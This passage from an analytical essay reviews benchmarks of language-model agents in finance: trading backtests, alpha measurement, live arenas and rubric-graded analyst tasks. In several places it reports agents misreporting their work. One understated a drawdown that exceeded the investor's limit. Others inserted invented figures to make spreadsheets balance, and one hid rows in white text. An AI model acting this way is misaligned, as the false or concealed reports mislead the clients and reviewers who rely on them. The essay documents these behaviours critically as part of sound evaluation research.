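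None of the 150 sessions passed. The agents included Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the 120 sessions in which the model had tools, 55 kept their data within the cutoff and 63 placed every trade after its signal, but none delivered trades that reproduced the reported return. The simulated investor was still satisfied in 35 sessions. In one of them, the agent reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96%, but its own figures implied 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

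No session passed, partly because the test was demanding. A five-minute limit cut off 70% of the agents' turns, and nearly every session failed two strict checks on completeness. Without those two checks, two sessions would have passed. Many of the other failures were also omissions, since 29 of the 35 reports that satisfied the investor lacked either a trade log or prices. Still, a client who received one of these reports could not have known whether its return was real. FinCosmos tests the honesty of a backtest rather than trading skill, because it doesn't measure whether a strategy makes money.

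### Exposure and alpha

Suppose a portfolio is half cash and half shares that follow the market. In 2022, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. The portfolio would have lost about 9.3%, beating the market by about nine percentage points without any skill in choosing stocks.

Factor exposure is the part of a portfolio's return explained by broad movements of this kind, and alpha is the return that remains after removing it. To separate them, Wang fits this equation to each agent's daily returns:

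$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_G G_t + \beta_W W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's return on day $t$ minus the return on Treasury bills, a nearly riskless investment, and $M_t$ is the market's return minus the same amount. The other three factors are the returns of small companies compared with large ones ($S_t$), of growth stocks compared with the market ($G_t$), and of recent winners compared with recent losers ($W_t$). Each $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with a factor, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the day's return that the other terms don't explain. The half-invested fund has a $\beta_M$ of 0.5 and an alpha of zero.

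Six models traded 56 large US stocks in three periods of rta-bench-1. The table shows the range of the models' average returns in runs with hidden names:

| Period | S&P 500 fund | The six models | Trend-following rule | Models' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| January to 11 November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |

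All six models beat the market in 2022, and a benchmark limited to that year could have made them look like careful investors. But they also held much of their money in Treasury bills in the other years, and so missed part of the market's gains. They also timed their moves between stocks and cash poorly. In the 2020 crash, they had on average 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the recovery was over.

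Wang analysed 91 runs, some with the names visible, and found no statistically significant alpha in any of them. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each of the agents' 9,101 trades with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. On average, the runs ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives; an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th.

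For the same purpose, the earnings study uses the simpler comparison of buying before every announcement. That strategy gained 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements, so its profit depended mainly on the year.

In a second test, agents had to judge whether the market had overreacted when bad news made a stock fall by at least 3%. The agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned about each case in four steps. When it could see the names, it judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be too large, and it bought after 96% of all the falls. It made about as much profit as a rule that bought every time, although someone who read only one of its explanations might have thought it was being selective.

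### Luck and the choice of test

A year of daily returns is a small sample. In rta-bench-1, the alpha of a single run has a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so it would have to be about 14% to be statistically significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which most investors would welcome, would reach significance in only about one run in ten. No single run did so, but this is weak evidence that the agents lack skill.

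The average over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. As a group, these agents very probably had no alpha worth paying for, though a particular model could still have had a small one.

The results of individual models show how much luck can affect returns. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, had the highest average alpha in 2020, at 7.7% a year, and it usually bought one stock and held it.

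Choosing among several tests after seeing the results makes luck look like skill. If a team tried 20 independent versions of an agent whose true alpha was zero, each with a standard error of 7.2 points, the highest measured alpha would be about 13% on average. Readers might see only that version in the published paper. FinMem's developers did this on a small scale when they reported the risk setting with the highest return.

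The choice of stocks can have a similar effect. A backtest has survivorship bias when it covers only companies that are still successful today. An agent that picked at random from the 56 stocks of rta-bench-1 would have seemed skilled in 2020, because Wang took the list from the largest companies of 2026. An equal investment in all 56 would have gained 40.1% that year, far more than the S&P 500 fund.

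Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtest called FINSABER to reduce these problems. It covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the stock exchange. They began by running FinMem again on four of its original stocks, from October 2022 to April 2023:

| Stock | Buy-and-hold | FinMem as first reported | FinMem with GPT-4o | FinMem with GPT-4o mini |
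|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% |

The original runs used GPT-4 Turbo and the new ones include trading fees, so this is not an exact replication. But a return that falls from 62% to 5% after a change of model and some small fees is not a stable property of the agent. The smaller model also beat the larger one on three of the four stocks. Nguyen and Pham point to another change in the same project's results, where the 23% gain on Microsoft over six months became a 22% loss over eight months with costs included.

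Over the two decades, the advantage of the language-model agents over other strategies shrank considerably. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones. These poor results are more convincing because most of the period came before the models' training cutoffs, so memory should have helped them. Good results would have been hard to trust for the same reason. A longer backtest reduces the role of luck but also includes more years that the model has read about.

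### Live arenas

In live arenas such as LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader, models trade on current prices. A model can't have memorized what happens next, and a misdated headline can't reveal it. The drawback, as Wang notes, is that each day happens only once. Nobody can repeat LiveTradeBench's 50-day test to see how much the results vary, and models released later can't trade on the same days.

In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models $10,000 each in simulated money to trade for seven weeks from 19 November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 4.3%. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on general benchmarks than the other two, and Jiang and colleagues infer that general ability does not carry over to trading. They say the returns differed because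 GPT-5 and Claude tend to repeat the market's consensus.

Seven weeks of trading with one account per model is too little evidence for that explanation. A few large positions in stocks that happened to rise could produce the same gap, and the researchers looked for its causes after they knew the results. Their comparison with human investors is also weak because it includes only two funds, which gained about 10% and 8%. They chose the manager of one of them, Bill Miller, partly because he had beaten the S&P 500 for 15 years in a row.

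*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested more models over a longer period, with 13 trading ten stocks from Shanghai's STAR Market at live prices from 2 March to 30 June 2026. Returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, and an equal investment in all ten stocks gained 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first. GPT-5.1 never placed an order, so its return was zero. The benchmark measures returns, drawdowns and ratios such as the Sharpe ratio, which don't show how much of Claude's gain came from exposure.

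### Judging the decision instead of the profit

Liu and colleagues also used their arena's records to check, for each trade, whether the agent's report matched the order it had placed, whether the available evidence supported its reasons, and whether it was right about its cash and holdings. Two of the researchers, who had backgrounds in finance, independently judged the reasons and the agent's statements about its account, and outside practitioners helped settle disagreements.

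At 73% of the agents' 1,070 trading points, at least one of these checks failed or could not be confirmed because the records were incomplete. Most of the problems concerned evidence. An agent might cite a company's growing revenue as a reason to buy while ignoring large losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest return, had problems at 68% of its trading points, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 52%. A bank that has to explain its trades to a regulator might prefer GPT-5.2 for this reason alone.

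Liu and colleagues also replayed the period without the trades that had evidence problems, and the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. This suggests that poorly supported trades cost money. But removing so many trades also changes how much an agent has invested, so exposure may again explain some of the gain.

The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues grades reasoning directly. It contains about 201,000 investment decisions by 151 investors and commentators, many of whom publish on YouTube. A model receives recent events and a description of an investor, then writes an argument and makes a decision. A model judge scores the argument from 0 to 5 for how well it uses the events and for how plausible its logic is. The average of these two scores makes up half of the total, and the other half depends on profit and on the share of decisions that made money:

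| Model | Use of events | Plausibility | Average profit | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 16.7% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.7% | 5.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.4% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.8% | 3.1 |

Qwen3-Max has the lowest average reasoning score of the four models, 2.5, but it ranks second because its decisions made more money. Profit therefore still affects the ranking, although the benchmark was meant to look past it. The plausibility scores differ by only 0.3 points, so they hardly separate the models. The text also doesn't match the table. It refers to five models and says that four of them earned full marks for their results, but the table lists four models, and subtracting their reasoning scores from their totals leaves between 0.15 and 4.35 points out of 5 for results.

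Another, more general drawback of grading arguments is that the grades depend on someone's opinion of what a good argument is, while profit does not. The human decisions in this benchmark come from people with large audiences, whose own skill nobody has established.

### What a finding of no alpha shows

The main limitation of rta-bench-1 is its choice of models. The six range from Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and don't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which led the Japanese examinations. A stronger model might find something in the same information that these six missed. The agents also made decisions only once every five trading days, had no tools, and traded only very large companies, whose prices react to news quickly. AStockArena includes larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't measure alpha.

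Greater ability may not lead to higher trading profits, whether the trader is a language model or a person. Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market after fees, but that doesn't show they can't read a balance sheet. As with FinBen's price forecasts, other investors have usually acted on the same information first, so even a perfect reading of Marlow's profit warning earns nothing if the shares have already fallen by the right amount.

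One of Wang's side experiments is an example of this. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines, and Wang compared its ratings with the next day's returns. When returns were measured from the close on the day of the headline, and so included the market's reaction to evening news, the correlation was 0.050 for the model and 0.032 for a word list, so the model apparently read the headlines better. The model's correlation fell to 0.021 when returns were measured from the first price at which a trader could have acted on the news, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain.

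A finding of no alpha is therefore good evidence against a company's claim that its trading agent's returns make it worth buying, but weak evidence that the model is bad at finance. It also can't show that the model is worse than a human professional unless the professional's returns are analyzed the same way.

Detecting skill from returns also takes many years. With the standard error found in rta-bench-1, a true alpha of 5% a year would be expected to reach significance after about eight years of trading, and an alpha of 2% after about fifty. This is a problem for judging human managers too, but the same manager can be tracked for years, while developers replace their models within months. No model will trade live for long enough, so the extra years have to come from backtests on periods that its training data may cover.

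The same agents were much better at following instructions than at choosing stocks. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to keep 30% of the money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or weak. The average share of money it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points overall. The rule did not measurably change the return, but the largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. An investor who already has a strategy could find this ability to follow instructions useful, but a ranking by profit would not measure it.

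## Analyst assignments graded against experts' criteria

Distinguishing skill from luck in trading returns can take years, and employers rarely wait that long to judge an analyst. Instead, a senior colleague reads the analyst's valuation, checks the sources of its figures and decides whether it can go to a client. Several benchmarks imitate this review by giving an agent a professional task and grading the result against a rubric.

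### Research in company filings

Vals AI runs the Finance Agent test. *Finance Agent Benchmark*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, describes 537 questions about US companies, written by professionals with at least two or three years' experience at large investment banks. The model being tested can search the web and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, save documents and retrieve passages from them.

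One question is how gross profit per unit at the car dealer Carvana changed from 2019 to 2024. According to the expert's answer, it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of more efficient operations and new products such as loan fees. The rubric has five separate checks for the two amounts, the growth rate and the two causes, and a sixth for anything that contradicts the expert's answer. GPT-4o drafted the rubrics from the experts' answers, and the researchers reviewed them. A model judge applies the checks one at a time, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

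OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 46.8%, when the nine question categories were weighted equally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the most questions correctly, 52.0% compared with 51.4% for o3, so the paper's statement that no model surpassed 50% is true only of the weighted average. The paper also concludes that models fall well short of human experts, but it gives no score for the experts, whose answers form the answer key. The assignments are small, taking the experts an average of 16.8 minutes per question.

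In June 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) replaced the easy look-up categories with harder work, such as comparing the prices paid in past mergers. It narrowed the tolerance for numerical errors, gave agents a calculator and share prices, and raised the number of questions to 927, including 450 in a secret test set. Three models from different companies now judge the answers.

Version 2 also introduced partial credit with "dealbreakers", the facts or numbers that an answer must get right to receive any credit. For example, a question might ask for a new valuation of Marlow Pumps after its profit warning, with a share price of €30 as the dealbreaker. An answer that gives the right price but omits an explanation might score 80%, while one that gives €45 scores zero even if its explanation is excellent.

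Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June with 57.9%. The best scores exceeded 70% on earnings analysis and general questions about filings, but reached only 23% on financial modelling and past mergers. By 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent* had moved to version 2.1, with these results among others:

| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 |
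| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 |
| 20 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 62.93% | $0.47 |
| 31 | GPT-6 Astra | 60.43% | $7.82 |

Only 6.5 points separate first place from 20th. If version 2.1 still uses about 450 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of about four points either way. The order of the top ten is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model over another. Price is a better reason, since Inkling 2 Small scores within two points of the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the price. The rise in the top score since June is hard to interpret because both the models and the version of the test changed.

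### The price of Corliss

A question that an expert can answer in 17 minutes lacks much of what makes a long assignment difficult. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 assignments from investment banking and private equity (the business of buying whole companies), which take a professional 27.1 hours on average. For each assignment, the agent receives a request of about 240 words and a data room (a collection of emails, contracts, spreadsheets and notes). The data rooms average 19 files, some of which contradict one another. The rubrics average 84 criteria, which cover the output, the workflow behind it and the judgement it shows.

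In the published sample task, an investment firm wants to buy a company called Corliss. The seller's side asks for $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts, known as the Quarrie parts, go into production. The agent has to recommend a price to a committee that meets that afternoon. The reference solution runs as follows:

1. Both parts need the same approval, which has a probability of 95%, and each then needs to pass its own trial, with a probability of 90%. The chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 76.95%. The firm's pricing rules require 80%, so the valuation includes no earnings from Quarrie.
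2. Corliss's sustainable earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation are $7.52 million. Comparable companies are worth about 8.735 times that measure, which makes the business worth about $65.7 million. After subtracting debt and a working-capital adjustment, the buyer can pay at most $53.9 million for the shares.
3. One group of shareholders must receive $18.5 million in cash. The sale documents let the buyer choose the completion date, and choosing 1 April 2026 changes how the shareholders divide the money. The price that satisfies this group falls from $52.06 million to $50.80 million.
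4. With the same date, the seller's proposal would cost $50.60 million plus 76.95% of $3 million, or $52.91 million. The firm should therefore offer $50.80 million in cash.

Criteria for the workflow catch mistakes that may not show in the recommendation. An agent that counted the shared approval once for each part would calculate a chance of 73.1%. That is also below 80%, so the agent would leave out Quarrie's earnings, as the reference solution does, and might well recommend the same price. One of the task's 136 criteria checks that the workbook counts the approval only once.

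Hahn and colleagues report that in one acquisition task, every attempt by a frontier model missed a $1.25 million saving from moving the closing date, which matches the Corliss figures. Several of the models had found the clause that let the buyer choose the date but had not worked out what that right was worth.

The models also often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they worked out how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task about drug royalties, they applied the payment caps and milestones correctly to a forecast that omitted a sales channel. Suppose a bank will lend Marlow three times its yearly earnings, excluding one-off gains, and an agent uses €80 million, which includes a €10 million gain from selling a warehouse. The agent will multiply correctly but approve €30 million too much.

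This differs from the results for FinanceReasoning, where DeepSeek-R1 rarely copied the wrong number. That test supplied the figures needed for each problem, but a data room contains several plausible earnings figures, and choosing among them is part of the task.

The leading scores on DeepFinance, with ten attempts at every task, were:

| Model | Criteria met | 95% confidence interval | Cost per task |
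|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5% to 66.2% | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2% to 64.4% | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 46.0% to 63.9% | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9% to 62.2% | $1.17 |

The differences among these four are not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 cost the most, $12.02 per task, and met 45.6% of the criteria.

### Experts on the same rubric

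Hahn and colleagues give the time that professionals need but no human score, so 57.6% could be far below a good analyst's result or fairly close to it. Krumdick and colleagues provide such a comparison in FrontierFinance. Its 25 tasks require complete financial models, usually spreadsheets that forecast a company's accounts or test whether a buyer could repay the debt used to acquire it. On the ten tasks that experts graded, the results were:

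| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Models to rebuild from scratch | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human expert on three of the ten tasks. It trailed by 6.3 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval for that deficit runs from about −2 to 14, so ten tasks are too few to establish that the experts were better. The evidence that they were better than Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger, with an average deficit of 15.4 points and an interval from about 5 to 26. Both models are older than those that lead DeepFinance.

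The experts' spreadsheets worked, but some of their forecasts were crude, such as assuming that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales. The agents extracted information well and explained it coherently, but their spreadsheets often had faults that a reviewer who looked only at the totals could easily miss. They often typed fixed numbers where formulas belonged, so a debt payment could be correct at first but fail to update when someone changed the interest rate. They also often inserted invented values to make a balance sheet balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with text in white, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

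### Partial credit and finished work

A high average across criteria can coexist with very few flawless pieces of work. If a task has $n$ independent criteria and the agent meets each with probability $p$, it meets all of them with probability $p^n$. For a rubric of 84 criteria and a success rate of 97%:

$$0.97^{84} \approx 0.08$$

The agent would earn 97% in partial credit but produce a flawless result only about 8% of the time. To be flawless half the time, it would need a 99.2% chance of meeting each criterion.

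In practice, the criteria depend on one another. A wrong earnings figure for Corliss would also make the valuation and the maximum price wrong, and perhaps the recommendation. Hahn and colleagues warn for this reason that the number of failed checks is not the number of separate mistakes in reasoning. When failures occur together, flawless attempts are more common than the formula predicts. At the extreme, if all 84 criteria succeeded or failed together, an agent with an average of 97% would be flawless 97% of the time. DeepFinance reports only the average, which doesn't determine the pass rate.

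Vals AI published both measures for version 2 of Finance Agent. The strongest models answered about 46% of the questions perfectly, and scores under the partial-credit rule were 11 to 13 points higher for the models in the table. The gap is modest partly because a failed dealbreaker sets an answer's credit to zero. A model with a partial-credit score of 58% and 46% perfect answers earned, on average, only about a fifth of the available credit on its imperfect answers.

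The rule matters most when the one missing item is important. Suppose a note on Marlow meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria:

| Scoring rule | The missed criterion is minor | The missed criterion is a dealbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | 90% |
| Partial credit with dealbreakers | 90% | 0% |
| All criteria required | 0% | 0% |

In SECQUE, Ben Yoash and colleagues also calculated scores with half marks for partly correct answers, which raised GPT-4o's score from 69% to 79%. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were therefore partly correct and about 11% were wrong.

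A firm that lets an agent send work straight to clients should care about how many answers contain dealbreakers and how many are perfect. If an analyst will check and repair each draft, repair time matters most. Krumdick and colleagues come closer to measuring this when they ask whether rebuilding a spreadsheet would be quicker than correcting it. Requiring a draft to meet every criterion would be too strict for this purpose, since their human experts averaged 77.2% and only one of the experts' ten spreadsheets needed rebuilding.

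### From the examination to the job

A bank might reason that GPT-6 Astra can do a junior analyst's work because it would pass the accountancy examination, and people who pass that examination can do the work.

The model's average of 93.6% in JFinBench, by Sugiura and colleagues, supports the claim about the examination.

The claim about people is plausible, but an examination question supplies facts that people at work have to find. An analyst using the Corliss data room has 18 files, some of them outdated or conflicting, and nobody has marked the important clause. The best models in DeepFinance did this part of the work badly. They could calculate a payment with a 76.95% chance but did not use the completion date.

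The claim also has to carry over from people to models, whose abilities can be much more uneven, as the essay scores of Claude 3 Opus showed. The FrontierFinance spreadsheets are another example, because the agents gave competent explanations but still invented numbers to make a financial statement balance. An accountant who can explain how the three main statements fit together would rarely do this, and would know that a reviewer would object.

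A score of 70% is also less acceptable on an analyst's assignment than on an examination. A candidate who passes with 70% has shown broad knowledge of the syllabus, and the wrong answers harm nobody. But when a valuation fails 30% of its checks, the error may be in the price a client is about to pay.

A good examination result is therefore not enough to show that a model can do the job. It may still help to predict which model will do it better. Three models appear under the same name in all three of these tests:

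| Model | JFinBench, no tools | Finance Agent v2.1 | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 60.43% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 61.49% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2% | 61.72% | 21.5% |

JFinBench and DeepFinance rank the three models in the same order, with wide gaps between them, but on Finance Agent the order is reversed and the scores are almost level. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 50.9% on JFinBench, the lowest of 12 models, but its 63.32% on Finance Agent is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but their results show that an examination may predict performance on one kind of professional work and not another. Similarly, in FinRiskAtlas, a firm that chose a model by its knowledge score would have lost 18 points on extracting information.

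GPT-6 Astra's three scores aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks grade answers differently. Most JFinBench questions are multiple choice, so even guessing earns marks. Version 2 of Finance Agent gives no credit for an answer that fails a dealbreaker. DeepFinance has no such rule and counts the share of criteria met, including many small ones. Changing any of these rules would change the percentages even if the model stayed the same. The scores therefore don't show that the model loses a third of its ability when it moves from examination questions to analyst assignments.

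The software around the model differs too. GPT-6 Astra had no tools in JFinBench, Vals AI's standard set in Finance Agent, and OpenAI's own Codex agent in DeepFinance. A second benchmark called FrontierFinance, by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) at the company Samaya AI, compares tools on 220 investment-research requests. GPT-5.5 met 20.7% of the criteria with a plain web search and 43.5% with a version of the Finance Agent tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 30.5% with either, so the choice of tools determines which of the two models ranks higher.

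*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, by Hudson (2026) of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, treats each benchmark as a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins, and combines the results into ratings for particular kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on two of the three tests above and loses on the third. This method avoids comparing raw percentages, but somebody still has to decide which tests resemble the bank's work. Hudson also gives more weight to tests that many developers report, so a specialised test that suits a bank well may have little influence on the ratings.

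### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

A correct answer can lose marks if the rubric's writers did not foresee it. In one example published with version 2 of Finance Agent, the question is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates in 2020 or 2025. US health insurers must refund part of their premiums if they spend too little of them on medical care. The model answered that the company as a whole had spent enough on care but that individual plans owed rebates in both years, and it cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary had paid to customers in Missouri.

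The answer scored 60 because the rubric required it to state that Centene owed no rebate in either year. But insurers calculate these rebates separately for each state and type of plan. If the model's figures are right, its answer is more accurate than the key, even though Vals AI's rules for writing questions require a single, unambiguous answer.

The problem is greater for open-ended requests. Two analysts asked to find promising biotechnology companies could produce different but equally defensible lists. The Samaya AI team acknowledge this but say the effect evens out over many requests. Averaging removes accidental mismatches between an answer and a rubric, but not a consistent preference shared by the people who wrote the rubrics, such as a habit of valuing companies in one way.

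Model judges add another source of error. Krumdick and colleagues compared one with their expert graders. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' when it had only a rough scoring guide, and 0.62 when it had a detailed rubric. The judge still gave the models' work higher marks than the experts did. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9% on their ten. The expert graders' marks put the model behind the human experts, who scored 77.2%, but comparing the judge's figure with that score would put it ahead.

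Running an automated judge several times on each answer slightly improves its agreement with experts. For SECQUE, Ben Yoash and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each answer and added up the marks. On 124 answers graded by experts, this combined judge agreed with the experts 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a single run. Agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher, because the team picked questions on which automated judges differed. But they also used the same 124 answers to choose the cut-off points between marks, which inflates the combined judge's agreement rate.

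DeepFinance involved 4,620 attempts and roughly 388,000 verdicts on individual criteria. Hahn and colleagues describe expert reviews of disputed grades but don't report how often their graders agreed with independent human experts. The confidence intervals in their table cover variation between tasks and attempts, so they would not reveal a grader that was consistently too generous.

DeepFinance's roughly 1,760 criteria also don't make up for its having only 21 assignments, because a model that is unusually good at valuing companies like Corliss will meet many of the criteria in the Corliss assignment at once. Ten attempts at each assignment reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers but don't add new kinds of deal. This is why GPT-6 Astra's confidence interval is almost 17 points wide.

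Most of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. On Samaya AI's own benchmark, FrontierFinance, the company's system met 56.0% of the criteria, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%, and cost less than half as much. Samaya AI selected the 220 public requests from a pool of more than 4,500 and kept the rest for internal development and future releases. If its engineers used those to improve the system, they had an advantage over other developers, who had no access to them. The lead may be real, but an independent test would be better evidence. Samaya AI has at least released the requests, rubrics and grading program, so other researchers can check for bias.

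Vals AI keeps the test questions secret, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding errors like the possible one about Centene. It also licenses 450 validation questions, sampled to match the secret ones in category and difficulty. A developer who paid for them could prepare a model for the test better than one who did not. *Investing in Vals*, the venture capital firm a16z's announcement of its investment, describes the company's tests as a move from testing whether a model can pass the bar examination to testing whether it can do legal research. The distinction is sound, but a16z has a financial interest in customers accepting it.

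A bank could avoid some of these conflicts by writing its own assignments and having its own staff grade them. Hudson explains that this is hard to sustain because the bank has to complete security, legal and supplier checks before giving a model internal documents, and developers release new models faster than the bank can finish the checks. The staff would also have to keep replacing the assignments as products and regulations change. Public benchmarks are cheaper for drawing up a shortlist, but Hudson still requires a separate internal review before the bank uses any shortlisted model.

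## Whether the three phases describe a sequence

"Phases" suggests an order in time. Dou and colleagues, who proposed the three-phase account, name two benchmarks for each phase, so a first check is to see when those six appeared online:

| First appeared | Benchmark | Source | Phase in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | FinEval | Guo and colleagues | Knowledge |
| October 2023 | FinGPT instruction benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Language |
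| November 2023 | CFBenchmark | Lei and colleagues | Language |
| February 2024 | FinBen | Xie and colleagues | Decision |
| June 2024 | FinTruthQA | Zhou and colleagues | Knowledge |
| December 2024 | InvestorBench | Li and colleagues | Decision |

The six benchmarks did not come out in the order of the phases. The oldest is a knowledge examination, released two months before the older of the two language benchmarks. FinBen, from the decision phase, came out four months before FinTruthQA, from the knowledge phase.

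The benchmarks partly fit the predicted order. The six benchmarks form 12 pairs from different phases, and nine of those pairs are in that order. But a random shuffle would put at least nine pairs in order one time in six, so these examples are very weak evidence for a sequence. The benchmarks also span only 16 months. A benchmark takes months to build, so some of these teams were probably working at the same time, and none needed to wait for an earlier phase to finish.

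The date for FinEval is that of the original examination, before Guo and colleagues added agent tasks.

### What FinTruthQA tests

For FinTruthQA, Zhou and colleagues collected 906,719 exchanges from the websites where investors question companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They chose 6,000 at random, and four accounting students, working in two pairs, labelled them on four points:

- whether the investor is asking a real question, as opposed to making a suggestion or complaint
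- whether the question is relevant to investment
- how readable the company's answer is, from 1 to 4
- how fully it answers the question, from 1 to 3

In one published example, an investor asks how many shareholders the company had on 10 February, and the company replies that it had 65,409. The labels are "yes", "yes", 4 and 3.

Zhou and colleagues report F1 scores above 95% on the first two points and call this strong performance. But a program that always answered "yes" would score 95.8% and 99.6%, because 919 of the 1,000 test entries are real questions and 910 of the 917 questions in the relevance test concern investment.

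The last point, how fully the company answers, is much harder. The table includes BERT, a small language model of an older type, and FinBERT, a version of it trained on financial text:

| Model | Preparation | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | Investor questions and answers, then labelled examples | 80.0% |
| FinBERT | Labelled examples | 78.2% |
| BERT | Labelled examples | 77.9% |
| GPT-4 | None | 67.4% |
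| Always answering "3" | None | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 | None | 60.5% |

GPT-5 did worse than a program that gives every answer full marks, although it was much better at recognising the less common labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute the language models' difficulty partly to a need for financial knowledge. That explanation is hard to believe for GPT-5, which passed all three levels of the CFA examinations. Training on financial text also put FinBERT only 0.3 points ahead of BERT, which is less than the variation in scores between runs.

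The models that did well were trained on a few thousand of the annotators' own labels, so they could learn how these students distinguished a partial answer from a full one, whereas GPT-5 had only a written description. FinMA had the same advantage over GPT-4 on PhraseBank. Zhou and colleagues treat the four tasks as text classification, and FinTruthQA is best counted as a language task.

With this correction, the benchmarks fit the sequence less well. Only seven of the 11 pairs from different phases are in the predicted order, and the one remaining knowledge benchmark, FinEval, is older than all the others.

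### Forecasts and risk before 2023

Researchers were already testing programs on market analysis and risk assessment many years before contemporary benchmarks appeared, although Dou and colleagues give both as examples of what these benchmarks have added.

Four years before the first version of PhraseBank, *Predicting Risk from Financial Reports with Regression* (Kogan, Levin and colleagues, 2009) used the text of companies' annual reports to predict volatility, or how much their share returns would vary, over the following year. As in a decision task, the correct answers came from later share prices. The data covered 26,806 usable reports from 1996 to 2006, and the program counted words and short phrases in the section where managers discuss the company's finances. "Net loss" pointed to high volatility and "net income" to low. Past volatility alone was a strong predictor, with a mean squared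 error of 0.158. Adding the text reduced the error to 0.154, a small but statistically significant improvement.

Xu and Cohen (2018), in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*, built a test in which a program uses recent tweets and prices to predict whether a share will close higher or lower than the day before. The test covers 88 stocks over 2014 and 2015. They dropped the 39% of cases in which the price hardly moved, leaving 26,614, split almost equally between rises and falls. The 3,720 cases in their test set became one of FinBen's three forecasting datasets.

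These tests require a forecast but not a trade. The same is true of FinBen's forecasting tasks, which are partly why FinBen is an example of the decision phase. One could object that a forecast is not yet a decision, but the objection would apply equally to those tasks.

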